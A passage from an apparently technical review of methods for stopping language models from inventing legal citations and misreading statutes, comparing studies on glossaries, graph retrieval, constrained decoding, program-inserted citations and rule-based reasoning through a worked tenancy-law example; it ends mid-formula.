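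Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, so that no model could have learned the definitions in training. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 69.9% without definitions to 96.6% with the source definitions, but only to 70.8% when the model wrote its own explanation of each term. Without definitions, it got 44.2% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25.3% for made-up words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. Familiar words like "landlord" and "notice" are therefore the most likely to cause errors when a document redefines them.

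There are two good reasons to look up every defined term in a separate step, rather than only when the model seems unsure. On redefined common words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Ordinary retrieval also often missed the definition, which appeared in only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages retrieved in Wu and Xiao's contract experiments.

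The benefit of definitions depends on the task. When the model only had to find and extract a clause, giving it definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points out of 100, presumably because finding a clause rarely depends on exactly what a term covers.

Xuan and Kit tested the effect of a legal glossary by removing it from their translation system. This lowered an automatic score of translation quality by 4.6 to 4.8 points out of 100 for three models, all now dated. Qwen-14B's score, for example, fell from 81.86 to 77.11. This is good evidence that an official glossary improves legal wording, but the score does not count invented facts. Apparently no one has published an experiment that gives a model only a legal dictionary and counts the foreign facts in its answers with and without it.

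Evidence on ontologies is thinner. Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, in *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, a 2025 student research project, used the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes of pizzas, toppings and related things. They put 51 questions to six Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model answered with the question alone, with a hint to stick to pizza, and with the whole ontology in the prompt. The score was the similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer and a reference answer, out of 100:

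| Model | Question alone | With ontology (RDF/XML format) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 55.2 |

The hint alone added at most 1.3 points, so the gains came from the ontology's content. But giving Llama-3.3-70B the same ontology in another standard notation lowered its score to 39.7, below its score with no ontology. The ontology helped most with plain facts, such as the toppings on a particular pizza. On questions that combined several conditions, it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 46.2 to 36.0.

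Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that ontologies significantly reduce hallucinations, but they measured similarity, and an answer with the wrong number of days can still get a high similarity score. The experiment does show that larger models can use an ontology placed in the prompt. That ontology was small enough to fit in the prompt whole, whereas a program working with a large legal ontology would have to select the relevant part.

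Adding structured data to a prompt helps little if the data contains no new information. In *RuleSum*, Chauhan and Chandrashekar used GPT-4o to extract triples from US court cases and label each as part of the issue, the rule, its application or the conclusion. They put eight of the triples in the prompt for a summary. On 25 test cases, the summaries' similarity to the source document was 0.714 with the triples and 0.713 without. Their overlap with the wording of expert summaries was 0.192 with the triples and 0.193 without. The summaries written with triples were very slightly easier to read. These differences are negligible, although the paper describes its method as consistently better than the baseline. It did not measure factual errors. Unlike a contract's definition of "Trademarks", the triples came from the document being summarized, so they could not add any information to it.

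### Vague terms and case law

Some statutory terms have no precise definition. Chinese criminal law punishes theft from a "dwelling" more severely than ordinary theft, but courts have to decide whether a tent or a dormitory is one. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, tested 16 such terms by giving models the facts of real cases and asking whether the term applied. They compared several kinds of explanation in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-72B, the F1, averaged so that each term counted equally and expressed out of 100, was:

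| Explanation in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4 |
| Written by legal professionals | 65.3 |
| Official judicial interpretation | 66.5 |
| Written by the model from memory | 67.2 |
| Written by the model from earlier cases | 70.9 |

The official interpretations did no better than the model's own explanations, which had been almost useless in Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies. The results probably differ because a drafter can give a defined term any meaning, so a model has to be told that meaning, whereas it may have learned a good deal about "dwelling" from its training text. Luo and colleagues suggest that the official interpretations were too simple to settle difficult cases. In the explanations that drew on earlier cases, the examples from those cases were the most useful part.

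In *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain how courts had interpreted 42 phrases from the United States Code, such as "navigation equipment". One version gave the model only the statutory provision, while the other added sentences from court decisions that discussed the phrase, with their citations. Two legal scholars on the team compared the explanations in pairs without knowing how the two versions differed.

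Without the sentences, most of GPT-4's citations were real, but the scholars could not verify several, and the model had often made up what a real case said. When GPT-4 had the sentences, the scholars found no invented or misrepresented cases, and they never preferred the unaided version for factual accuracy. A dictionary definition could not have produced this improvement, because it would not have given the model real cases to cite.

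The remaining errors came from the sentences supplied. Some explanations of federal terms relied on state cases. One drew on a dissenting opinion, another on a decision that a later court had overturned, and some of the material discussed the same phrase in a different law. The team used only sentences that people had already labelled as highly valuable for explaining the phrase, so an automatic search would probably introduce more errors.

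## Retrieving provisions through a graph before the model writes

A working system has to find its own material, unlike GPT-4 in Savelka and colleagues' experiment. To answer a question about a statute, it needs the provision that answers the question and any others that change the answer. Most RAG systems look only for text that resembles the question, whereas graph retrieval also follows links between provisions.

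### Two searches of the Tenancy Act

Suppose the tenant who received notice on 10 August 2025 is three months behind with the rent and asks, "My landlord wants me out. How long do I have?" Section 15 of the Act reads: "Where sums due under the agreement have been outstanding for two months, section 12 does not apply and 14 days suffices." The correct answer is now 14 days, but a model given only section 12 will probably answer 60 days.

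In a similarity search, a program splits the Act into chunks in advance, often of a fixed length, and computes an embedding for each. It then embeds the question and returns the closest chunks, perhaps the top five. Both versions of section 12 should rank high, because they are nearly identical and both concern a landlord ending a tenancy. Section 15 mentions neither landlords nor moving out, so it could easily rank too low. A fixed-length chunk can also start partway through a section and omit the section number, so the model may cite the wrong section.

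Graph retrieval begins by finding starting nodes. The program can match names in the question to nodes (entity linking) or look for nodes with similar embeddings. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (2025) lists both among the methods in use.

The program then follows edges. Hierarchy edges lead from a sentence up to the section that contains it, or from a section down to its parts. Citation edges lead to the provisions that a section refers to and, followed backwards, to the provisions that refer to it. A program that follows citations only forwards will never get from the rule in section 12 to the exception in section 15, because section 15 mentions section 12 and not the other way round.

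The Rocchio algorithm can widen a search without a graph by shifting the question's embedding towards the average of the first results. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares Rocchio with the paper's own method, which follows citation links. In the tenant's case, Rocchio would mostly bring in more text that resembles section 12, while a citation link can lead to a provision that shares no words with the question.

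Section 12 may have dozens of neighbours, so the program next ranks the nodes and keeps the best. Finally, it puts their text in the prompt with identifiers such as "Tenancy Act, section 15". The model can then cite the provision correctly, and a later check can compare the citation with what the program supplied. For the tenant's question, the two searches might fetch the following:

| Provision | Similarity search | Graph retrieval |
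|---|---|---|
| Section 12, version 2 (60 days) | Yes, close in meaning to the question | Yes, as a starting node |
| Section 12, version 1 (30 days) | Yes, almost identical to version 2 | Not if the program checks the dates on the node |
| Section 20 (notice of a rent increase) | Probably, because it also concerns landlords and notice | Perhaps, but with a low rank if nothing links it to section 12 |
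| Section 15 (exception for unpaid rent) | Probably not | Yes, because it cites section 12 |

### How much of the cited law a search finds

*Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (Siddig, Tugeev and Georges, 2026) measured how well such searches find the provisions that judges cite. Its graph covers 58 German federal codes and has 168,469 nodes, ranging from whole codes down to single sentences and numbered or lettered items. Of its 240,507 edges, 22,253 record citations and the rest record which part of a code contains which.

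They tested it on 12,037 decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. For each decision, a program retrieved the five chunks of statute closest to the court's statement of the facts and compared them with the provisions the court had cited. The program ignored citations to codes outside the graph.

The team varied the size of the chunks. Larger chunks contain more provisions and so match more citations, but they also fill the prompt with more text. To allow for this, the team adjusted recall, the share of cited provisions that the retrieved chunks match, for the length of the chunks:

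token efficiency recall = (1,000 ÷ average chunk length in words) × recall

They calculated this at several depths. At code level, a chunk matches if it comes from the right code, even if from the wrong section. At subsection level, the code, section and subsection must all agree, except that a whole section matches any of its subsections.

| Chunk | Code level | Section level | Subsection level |
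|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered item | 12.89 | 2.93 | 2.05 |
| Numbered item | 14.23 | 3.25 | 2.27 |
| Sentence | 13.59 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Subsection | 7.78 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| Whole section | 3.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Plain 100-word chunk | 4.19 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

At code level, numbered items scored 14.23, more than three times the 4.19 of plain 100-word chunks, which ignore the structure of the code. Whole sections did worse than plain chunks at code and section level and only slightly better at subsection level, so splitting the text along the law's divisions doesn't always improve the score.

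However, dividing by length strongly favours short chunks. Subsection chunks average 70.6 words, so their score of 1.36 at subsection level corresponds to a recall of 1.36 × 70.6 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.10. The same calculation for the plain chunks gives 0.085. The subsection chunks therefore score 60% higher but found only about one more provision in every hundred cited. They also used less text, about 350 words for five chunks compared with 500, which is a modest advantage. At code level, numbered items score more than three times as high as the plain chunks, but they would have to average about 29 words to match the plain chunks' recall.

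A recall of 0.10 means the search missed nine out of ten cited provisions. Some misses are unavoidable, because a search that returns five subsections cannot find every provision in a decision that cites twenty. Siddig and colleagues also point to the difference between the narrative language of the facts and the abstract wording of statutes.

The team then followed the graph's edges one step from each retrieved chunk. Adding the whole section around each subsection raised recall to about 0.15, but it also raised the average text per chunk from 70.6 to 415.0 words. When the formula counted the extra words, the score fell from 1.36 to 0.36. However, five such chunks total only about 2,000 words, a short prompt for a current model. The longer prompt would serve a tenant who needs section 15 better, provided the model can pick out the relevant part.

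Adding the provisions that the retrieved sentences cite helped less, raising the sentences' score from 2.28 to 2.40 even before the formula counted the extra words. Most of the improvement over plain chunks therefore came from how the program split the text. The program also followed citations only forwards, so it would have missed section 15.

This study measured only retrieval. No model wrote an answer, and Siddig and colleagues say the effect on hallucination still has to be tested.

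### Choosing provisions and charges in criminal cases

Other researchers have given the retrieved provisions to a model and tested how it uses them. Criminal cases suit this test because the model can name the provisions or charges from the facts, and researchers can check its answer against the court's decision.

Shukla, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *NyayGraph*, built a graph of the Indian Penal Code. It contains 571 sections, their cross-references and the crime categories that India's official statistics use. The task was to read the facts of a case and pick the applicable sections from a list of 100. Their program finds the sections closest to the facts, then adds sections that those sections cite, sections that cite them and sections in the same crime category. The team compared a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the graph's results in its prompt, and also tested the graph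 search with no model choosing among the results:

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Model with graph text in the prompt | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Graph search alone | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.059 |

Precision is the share of the named sections that were correct. The graph search alone found the most correct sections but also returned the most wrong ones. Adding graph text to the prompt slightly raised the model's recall, but the model also named many more inapplicable sections, so its F1 fell. Shukla and colleagues conclude that a system needs to rank the graph's results better before the model can use them.

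All three results are very poor. The cases in this dataset cite an average of 3.78 of the 100 sections, so picking sections at random would give a precision of about 0.038, not far below the graph search's 0.044. The study has no run with similarity search alone, so the edges' contribution is unknown. It measured retrieval and accuracy but not fabrication, and the prompt told the model to choose only from the 100 real sections.

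Chen, Chen and colleagues had more success with a graph called CLAKG in *Leverage Knowledge Graph and Large Language Model for Law Article Recommendation* (2024). It contains all 452 articles of Chinese criminal law, 997 past cases and 3,405 short phrases, such as "accepting bribes", that a model extracted from the articles and experts reviewed.

GPT-4 first reads the facts of a new case and picks up to eight of the phrases. The program discards anything that isn't on the list, then collects every article with an edge to one of the remaining phrases. It ranks the articles with this formula:

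score of an article = the sum, over the chosen phrases, of cos(article, phrase)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which is higher when they point in a similar direction. The team derived these embeddings from the graph rather than the wording by training a neural network to tell real edges from made-up ones, which tends to place nodes with similar connections close together. The prompt contains the five highest-scoring articles, summaries of related past cases, and an instruction to choose from the five or report that none applies.

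On 173 test cases, GPT-4 alone named the right article 54.9% of the time. Adding documents found by keyword search raised this to 59.7%. CLAKG reached 67.6% without the past cases and 69.4% with them. The much larger open model Llama 3.1 405B improved from 61.9% to 78.6%.

A general-purpose method, Graph-RAG, scored only 17.9% on the same task, far below GPT-4 without retrieval. The team attribute this to the small collection of texts and to a generic graph poorly suited to the fine distinctions of Chinese criminal law. Much of CLAKG's advantage may therefore come from being designed for this one task, and that design work would have to be repeated for tenancy law.

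The paper also says that CLAKG reduces hallucinations. This is plausible, because the model can choose from five real articles instead of inventing one. But the experiments measured only accuracy, and did not separate wrong answers that named a real but inapplicable article from those that named a nonexistent one.

*LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between retrieval and the answer. Its graph has three layers. One links past cases to the articles and offences involved, another groups cases with similar features, and a third links each article to official interpretations and a checklist of its conditions. For fraud, the conditions are that the defendant fabricated facts or concealed the truth, that this caused the victim to make a mistake, and that the victim disposed of property because of the mistake.

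Three "agents", language models with separate instructions, use the graph in turn. The Researcher retrieves similar cases and the articles they cite. The Auditor compares the facts with each article's checklist and removes any article whose conditions the facts don't meet, along with the cases that depend on it. The Adjudicator names the charge and cites the remaining articles. For the tenancy question, an Auditor would keep section 15 for a tenant three months behind with the rent and remove it for a tenant a week late.

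With the small model Qwen3-8B, LegalGraphRAG predicted the charge correctly in 49.5% of cases on average across two Chinese datasets. The model alone scored 35.2%, plain RAG 33.3%, and the best other structured retrieval method 43.1%. The layered graph and the Auditor's checking both seem to help, since accuracy on one dataset fell from 40.9% to 33.7% without the graph and to 37.5% without the Auditor.

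This study measured retrieval and accuracy, both separately and together. In the combined measure, a prediction is "traceable correct" if the charge is right and the system retrieved the articles that the court applied. LegalGraphRAG had a larger share of these predictions than the other methods. This share measures grounding better than accuracy alone does, because it excludes lucky guesses and answers from memory. However, the explanation for a traceable correct prediction can still contain invented details, which the study did not count.

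### Questions about fines and everyday disputes

*Ontology-Based Knowledge Graph Approach for Legal Queries* (Pham, Dung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Vietnamese traffic law that returns provisions without having a chatbot write the answer. Its graph of the law has 616 nodes and 1,239 edges. The program turns the question into a small graph, splits it into parts that each concern one subject, and searches the law's graph for each part. It then keeps only the provisions that match every part. For example, "What is the penalty for driving a car with an expired driving license?" is split into one part about driving with a licence and another about the licence having expired.

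The system answered 166 of 201 questions correctly (82.6%). In a separate comparison with text search, its first five results included all the correct provisions for 56.1% of questions, compared with 44.1% for the best text method. With fifty results, the text method did slightly better, at 68.8% to 67.1%. The graph thus helped mainly by ranking the right provisions near the top, which matters most when only a few will fit in a prompt.

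Unlike a chatbot, a system that only returns stored provisions can't invent one. Pham and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 about the fine for riding a motorbike without a helmet. It gave the right amount, 400,000 to 600,000 dong, but cited the wrong provision and added that the police could hold the vehicle for seven days, a penalty that does not apply to this offence. The added penalty is a clear example of fabrication, but the study measured retrieval and correctness and did not report an overall fabrication rate.

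A stored provision can still be out of date. The graph system gave the fine for using a phone while riding as 600,000 to 1,000,000 dong, and Gemini gave it as 800,000 to 1,000,000. The paper calls both answers accurate, although the lower limits differ. The government amended this provision in 2021, so the graph system may have returned the old amount. That would be the same kind of error as answering "30 days" for section 12.

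The tenant's question most resembles those in *TUSI* (Karimi, Safayani and Basiri, 2026), a test of Persian legal question answering. It includes questions that people asked Iranian lawyers, paired with the articles that support the answers. The graph links 7,261 articles from 50 statutes to one another, to expert commentary and to binding Supreme Court rulings. The program finds the chunks most similar to the question, then adds every node directly linked to them.

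On 509 test questions, this raised recall, the share of relevant articles that appeared in the first five results, by up to 8 percentage points. The best version reached 41.22%. When keyword search chose the starting nodes, recall fell by 0.3 points, presumably because the neighbours pushed some correct articles out of the first five.

The gain in the answers was much smaller. On about 500 multiple-choice questions from the Iranian bar exam, the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 33.0% alone, 36.8% with plain RAG and 37.7% with the graph. The difference between plain RAG and the graph is only four or five questions. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 57.5% with no retrieval. Karimi and colleagues did not test it with the graph, so the benefit for a model of that strength is unknown.

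Another model graded the written answers to the lawyers' questions from 1 to 5. With the graph, Gemma's average for correctness rose from 1.95 to 2.42, while clarity fell from 3.83 to 3.64. This comparison had no plain RAG version, so the improvement may come from having any relevant law in the prompt. *TUSI* measured retrieval, accuracy and the graded quality of answers but did not count fabrications, so an answer with an invented article could receive the same grade as one with a misread deadline.

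### Why the right provision may not reach the answer

If the program chooses the wrong starting node, following edges usually makes the results worse. A tenant who writes "my landlord wants me out" doesn't use the Act's terms, and if the search starts from the section on rent increases, the neighbouring sections will probably be about rent too. *LegalMALR* (2026) notes that both keyword and embedding searches struggle when a question lacks legal terminology or involves several provisions. Karimi and colleagues found that the overlap in wording between questions and relevant passages was 0.03 for their legal questions, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions, a widely used general test.

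The embedding model can also miss important facts. Shukla and colleagues used one that processes only the first 512 tokens of a text, but the documents in their dataset average 2,406 words, so a fact that decides which section applies could easily come after that limit. CLAKG avoids part of this problem by using a language model to translate the facts into the graph's phrases.

Retrieval can start at the right node and still miss a relevant provision if the graph lacks the necessary edge. All the citation edges in the German graph stay within a single code. If a separate Housing Act contained the exception for unpaid rent, no citation path in a graph like this would lead to it from section 12. In Karimi and colleagues' graph, 66.4% of nodes have no outgoing links. Many of these provisions may really refer to nothing else, but others may depend on a rule they never mention. For example, an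 Act might say in its final part how to count days, and that rule would apply to section 12 even though neither provision cites the other.

A model may not be able to make up for a missing edge. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025) tested this on general knowledge by removing the fact that directly answered each question but leaving enough related facts to work out the answer. Most systems struggled to do so. If nobody has recorded that section 15 overrides section 12, the model may not be able to infer it from other links about unpaid rent.

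Adding more edges and following more of them creates the opposite problem. In a preliminary experiment for *LegalGraphRAG*, Chen and colleagues gave a model exactly the articles that applied to each case, then added other articles that were similar but did not apply:

| Articles in the prompt | Charge correct | Articles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct ones | 42.8% | 74.7% |
| Correct ones plus 2 others | 34.9% | 57.2% |
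| Correct ones plus 4 others | 32.9% | 51.1% |
| Correct ones plus 6 others | 29.8% | 46.8% |

The correct articles were in the prompt every time, so the whole decline came from the distractions. Similarity search can cause the same problem because it tends to return text that is similar but inapplicable. In graphs, heavily connected nodes are an additional weakness. A section of definitions may link to nearly every other section of an Act, and a program that adds every linked section will fill the prompt. Karimi and colleagues identify such hubs as a source of noise and propose giving edges different weights.

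*Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) compared legal RAG systems and found that better retrieval was associated with worse answers, while better reranking, which reorders the retrieved passages by relevance, was associated with better ones. These are correlations, but they fit the results from India, where the graph found more of the right sections and the model's answers got worse. They also suggest that recall is a poor guide to answer quality when nothing filters the results.

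Even after a perfect search, the model can still make errors. In the first row of the table above, the prompt contained only the correct articles, yet the model failed to name them correctly in about a quarter of cases. A current model would probably do better, but it could still answer "60 days" even with section 15 in its prompt.

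## Restricting what the model can write

Putting the right provisions in the prompt makes a correct answer more likely, but the model can still invent a section or case. To rule that out, a designer has to limit the output itself. A program can block citations that are not on a list, insert the citations itself, reject answers that the graph does not support, or do the legal reasoning and leave only the translation to the model.

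### Blocking citations that do not exist

Constrained decoding acts on the model's choice of the next token. The designer first stores every permitted citation in a trie, a tree in which citations with the same beginning share a branch. When the model starts a citation, the program follows the branch for the text so far and looks up which tokens can come next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

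p′(t) = p(t) ÷ S if token t is permitted, and p′(t) = 0 if it is not

Here p(t) is the model's original probability for the token, and S is the sum of the original probabilities of all permitted tokens. The program repeats this for each token until the citation is complete, then lifts the restriction.

Suppose the Tenancy Act has no section 14, because its numbers jump from 13 to 15. Asked about the August notice, the model has written "under section" and assigns these probabilities to the next number:

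| Next number | In the Act? | Original probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | 0.70 | 0 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60 |
| 21 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.40 |

The model can no longer cite section 14, but if the program picks at random according to the new probabilities, there is a 40% chance that it cites section 21, a real section about repairs. The rescaling also hides a sign that the model may not have known the answer. The model had put 70% of its probability on a section that does not exist, yet section 12 now looks like a fairly confident choice. A program could record how much probability it removed and abstain when the amount is large.

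Case names carry a greater risk because they run over several tokens. Suppose the model has written "Marsh v" and gives "Dunn" a probability of 0.95, but *Marsh v Dunn* does not exist. The list contains only *Marsh v Bell*, a boundary dispute, and *Marsh v Cole*, a shipping case, and the model gives "Bell" and "Cole" probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001. Masking raises these to 0.67 and 0.33, so the answer will cite one of two irrelevant decisions. A lookup would have caught *Marsh v Dunn* but will accept either real case. Some programs keep several partial citations and drop the least likely at each step, but *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* (2024) points out that a program cannot recover the right identifier after dropping its beginning.

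Restricting a model to real citations reliably prevents invented ones, but the model can still choose the wrong one. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), every constrained output was a valid option, while unconstrained models produced valid options 84% to 98% of the time when choosing among 500 to 5,000. In *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn everyday legal questions into identifiers for 55,348 Chinese statutory articles, using a trie to keep every identifier valid. The right article was among the model's first three results for 52.2% of questions, and among its first twenty for only 54.7%. The best conventional search had the right article in its first three results for 46.8%.

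A small test on real tenancy law had a similar outcome. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 27 questions about Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act. Of the provisions the model cited without help, 81% did not exist. The team then told the model to cite only provisions that a search had fetched, a looser restriction than a mask, and trained it to choose among them. Invented citations fell to zero, but the citation score reached only 0.481 out of 1, even with half credit for citing the right section but the wrong subsection. When the search missed the right section, the model cited a real one on a neighbouring topic. The score is probably too high, because the team picked the best of several set-ups on the same 27 questions.

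How much a mask helps also depends on how often the model invents citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked the sections of Thai statutes that models cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of 6,157 and Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940, so a mask would have changed almost nothing for these two models. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. Recalling case law is much harder. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to supply or complete case citations without consulting any source, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. A mask would ensure that the cited cases exist, but the model could still cite the wrong ones.

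One remedy is to add "no suitable authority" to the permitted list, but models underuse it. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, but the case's holding (a short statement of what the court decided) had been removed from the text. Models chose among five holdings and "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was right. Six generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. They ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have changed the result.

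The mask also does not correct the other error in the tenancy answer. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) notes that the permitted set can exclude items that are too old, so a designer could remove version 1 of section 12 from the set for a notice given in August. The model could then cite version 2 and still write "30 days", because the mask restricts only the citation.

### Having a program insert the citation

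Placeholders can also control the figure. The program fetches the relevant records from the graph and lists their fields in the prompt. The model writes field names in place of values, for example "Your landlord must give {v2.length} notice under {v2.citation}". The program checks that each field exists and replaces it with the stored value. The reader sees "Your landlord must give 60 days' notice under section 12 of the Tenancy Act". The model cannot mistype the number or the citation because the program inserts both.

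*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to make answers easier to check, since readers can trace each inserted value to the field it came from. In the paper's experiments, models placed the references accurately, and the text remained fluent and factual.

Some commercial services restrict quotations in a similar way. Anthropic's *Citations* extracts quoted text from the supplied documents, which guarantees that each citation points to a real passage. It normally splits documents into sentences, but developers can supply their own blocks, such as one for each section of an Act.

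A model that copies text exactly can still copy the wrong text. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a question-answering system for research papers as "hallucination-free" because its answers consist of passages copied from the papers. Human annotators had marked about two-thirds of the words selected by the paper's own small extraction model as relevant, and the model missed more than half of the words they had marked.

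In the tenancy answer, a model given the fields of both versions could choose {v1.length}, and the program would insert "30 days". If the graph gives the wrong length, the program will insert that too. The model can also write anything around the placeholder, so it could state that {v2.citation} allows notice by phone.

Finally, the model can bypass the placeholders by typing a citation as ordinary text. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that keeps a table of the evidence fetched for the current question and rejects any citation that is not in it. If a check fails, the system searches once more for better evidence or abstains.

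### Requiring a path through the graph

A model can still combine a real citation and a correct number wrongly. A stricter restriction therefore limits the relations it can write between entities, as well as the names it can use.

One version, *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), stores paths from the knowledge graph in a trie and masks any token that would leave them, so the model can write only chains of relations that exist in the graph. For example, after "Section 12, version 2 → requires notice of →", the model could write only "60 days". *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) lifts the restriction after each complete triple so that the model can write ordinary prose, and restores it when the model starts another triple. That prose can still misstate the triple.

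Another version lets the model draft freely and then checks the draft against the graph. *Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) does this for Indian law. IRAC stands for issue, rule, analysis and conclusion, a standard way to organise legal reasoning. To build the graph, a language model extracts these elements from each judgment, along with cited statutes and cases, and procedural steps such as a refusal of bail. Edges record that one case cites, overrules, distinguishes or conflicts with another, or that one procedural step leads to the next.

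When a question arrives, the program retrieves candidate cases from the graph and tells the model to cite only those. It then looks up each case cited in the draft and checks whether a later case overruled it and whether it conflicts with the others. It also checks whether any cited provision has been repealed. There are four possible results:

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
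| Valid | The checks find no problem | The user gets the answer with its citations |
| Conflict | Two cited cases disagree and no later decision resolves it | The user gets the answer with a warning |
| Invalid | A cited case is not in the graph | The model revises, up to twice, then the system abstains |
| Stale | A cited provision has been repealed | The model revises, up to twice, then the system abstains |

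Bose defines a claim as valid if the graph contains a path that supports every part of it. Two measures follow:

hallucination rate = claims with no supporting path ÷ all claims

path validity rate = answers whose every citation has a supporting path ÷ all answers

He proposes further measures, including the share of cited cases that are in the graph, the share of real conflicts that the system flags and the share of cited statutes still in force.

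The check in Bose's worked example is weaker than his definition. A user whose bail application failed in a lower court asks whether he can apply again. The model answers that he can apply to the High Court under section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure if circumstances have changed, and cites a 2004 Supreme Court case. The program confirms that the case exists, that no later case in the graph overruled it and that section 439 is still in force. It does not test whether the case supports the answer. India had replaced that Code on 1 July 2024, with exceptions for proceedings already under way, yet the example records section 439 as not repealed. The same checks would catch the invented case in the tenancy answer but accept "30 days", because section 12 has been amended, not repealed.

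Bose tested the system on only 51 Supreme Court judgments and ten questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary computer. Seven questions exceeded the five-minute limit. The system abstained on two others and answered one with two citations, both of which were in the graph. In a separate test, the program accepted eight real case names, all of which were in the graph, and rejected two invented ones. This test could not show how often the program rejects a real case that is missing from the graph. Bose's measures would count such a case as hallucinated, and Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, found that scores of this kind depend heavily on how complete the graph is. The work shows that the parts can work together, but not that the system reduces errors. Bose calls it a proof of concept and leaves a comparison with ordinary RAG for later.

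### Having a program work out the answer

The most restrictive method has an ordinary program do the reasoning instead of the model. A person or another model first translates the statute into formal rules. For section 12, one rule might be "if the landlord gives notice on or after 1 July 2025, the minimum length is 60 days". The model translates the user's story into facts in the same vocabulary, such as "date of notice: 10 August 2025". The program then applies the rules to the facts and derives "60 days". It could also calculate that the tenancy cannot end before 9 October.

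*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) presents a multi-agent system called SOLAR. In the first stage, one agent extracts concepts from a tax statute and another writes rules in formal logic. Other agents merge the results into an ontology, check it for consistency and write a program that calculates the tax. The system tests this program on training examples and revises it until the program gets them all right. In the second stage, an agent turns a description of a new taxpayer's situation into facts, a logic solver derives what follows from them, and the program calculates the tax.

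They tested the second stage on 96 problems from SARA, a set of questions about US federal tax, and compared it with two simpler methods. In one, the model answered directly from the statute and the facts, and in the other it wrote its own code for each problem. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the right amount. Under this lenient standard, 55 days would be correct for section 12.

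| Model | Direct answer | Own code | SOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.9% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.0% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.2% | 62.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.5% | 54.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.9% | 42.7% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.6% | 22.5% | 82.3% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 91.7% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | 82.3% | 96.9% | 77.1% |

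Sadowski and Chudziak report that models without built-in reasoning averaged 76.4% with SOLAR, 58.3% with their own code and 18.8% with direct answers. The SOLAR average excludes two further models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, because they could not produce output in the format SOLAR needs. Most of the gain over code came from DeepSeek V3 and Qwen. The gain was less than three points for the two GPT-4.1 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The weaker models also used an ontology built by a stronger one, OpenAI's o1. Both reasoning models did worse with SOLAR than with either simpler method. All these models are old now, and current ones mostly reason before they answer, so the accuracy gain may have largely disappeared.

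SOLAR's other advantage is that people can inspect each step, which made its failures easy to find. In one problem, Alice earned $33,408 in 2010 and could claim four itemized deductions. The ontology had no term for itemized deductions, so the agent left them out and the program calculated too much tax. The tenancy system would fail the same way if its vocabulary had no term for unpaid rent. A tenant could say he was three months behind, and the program would still derive 60 days instead of the 14 that section 15 requires.

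In other problems, the agent recorded that a couple filed a joint return but not who was married to whom, so the program did not combine their incomes. The logic was valid each time, but the solver could use only the facts it was given. A model that never writes the number of days can still cause a wrong answer by misreading the date of the notice.

### Training on corrupted citations

Training can make bad citations less likely without blocking them. One method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts it to favour the better one. A citation graph can supply such pairs without lawyers to label them. The program takes a text with real citations as the preferred answer, corrupts a citation, and uses the result as the rejected answer. Training then reduces this quantity:

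loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

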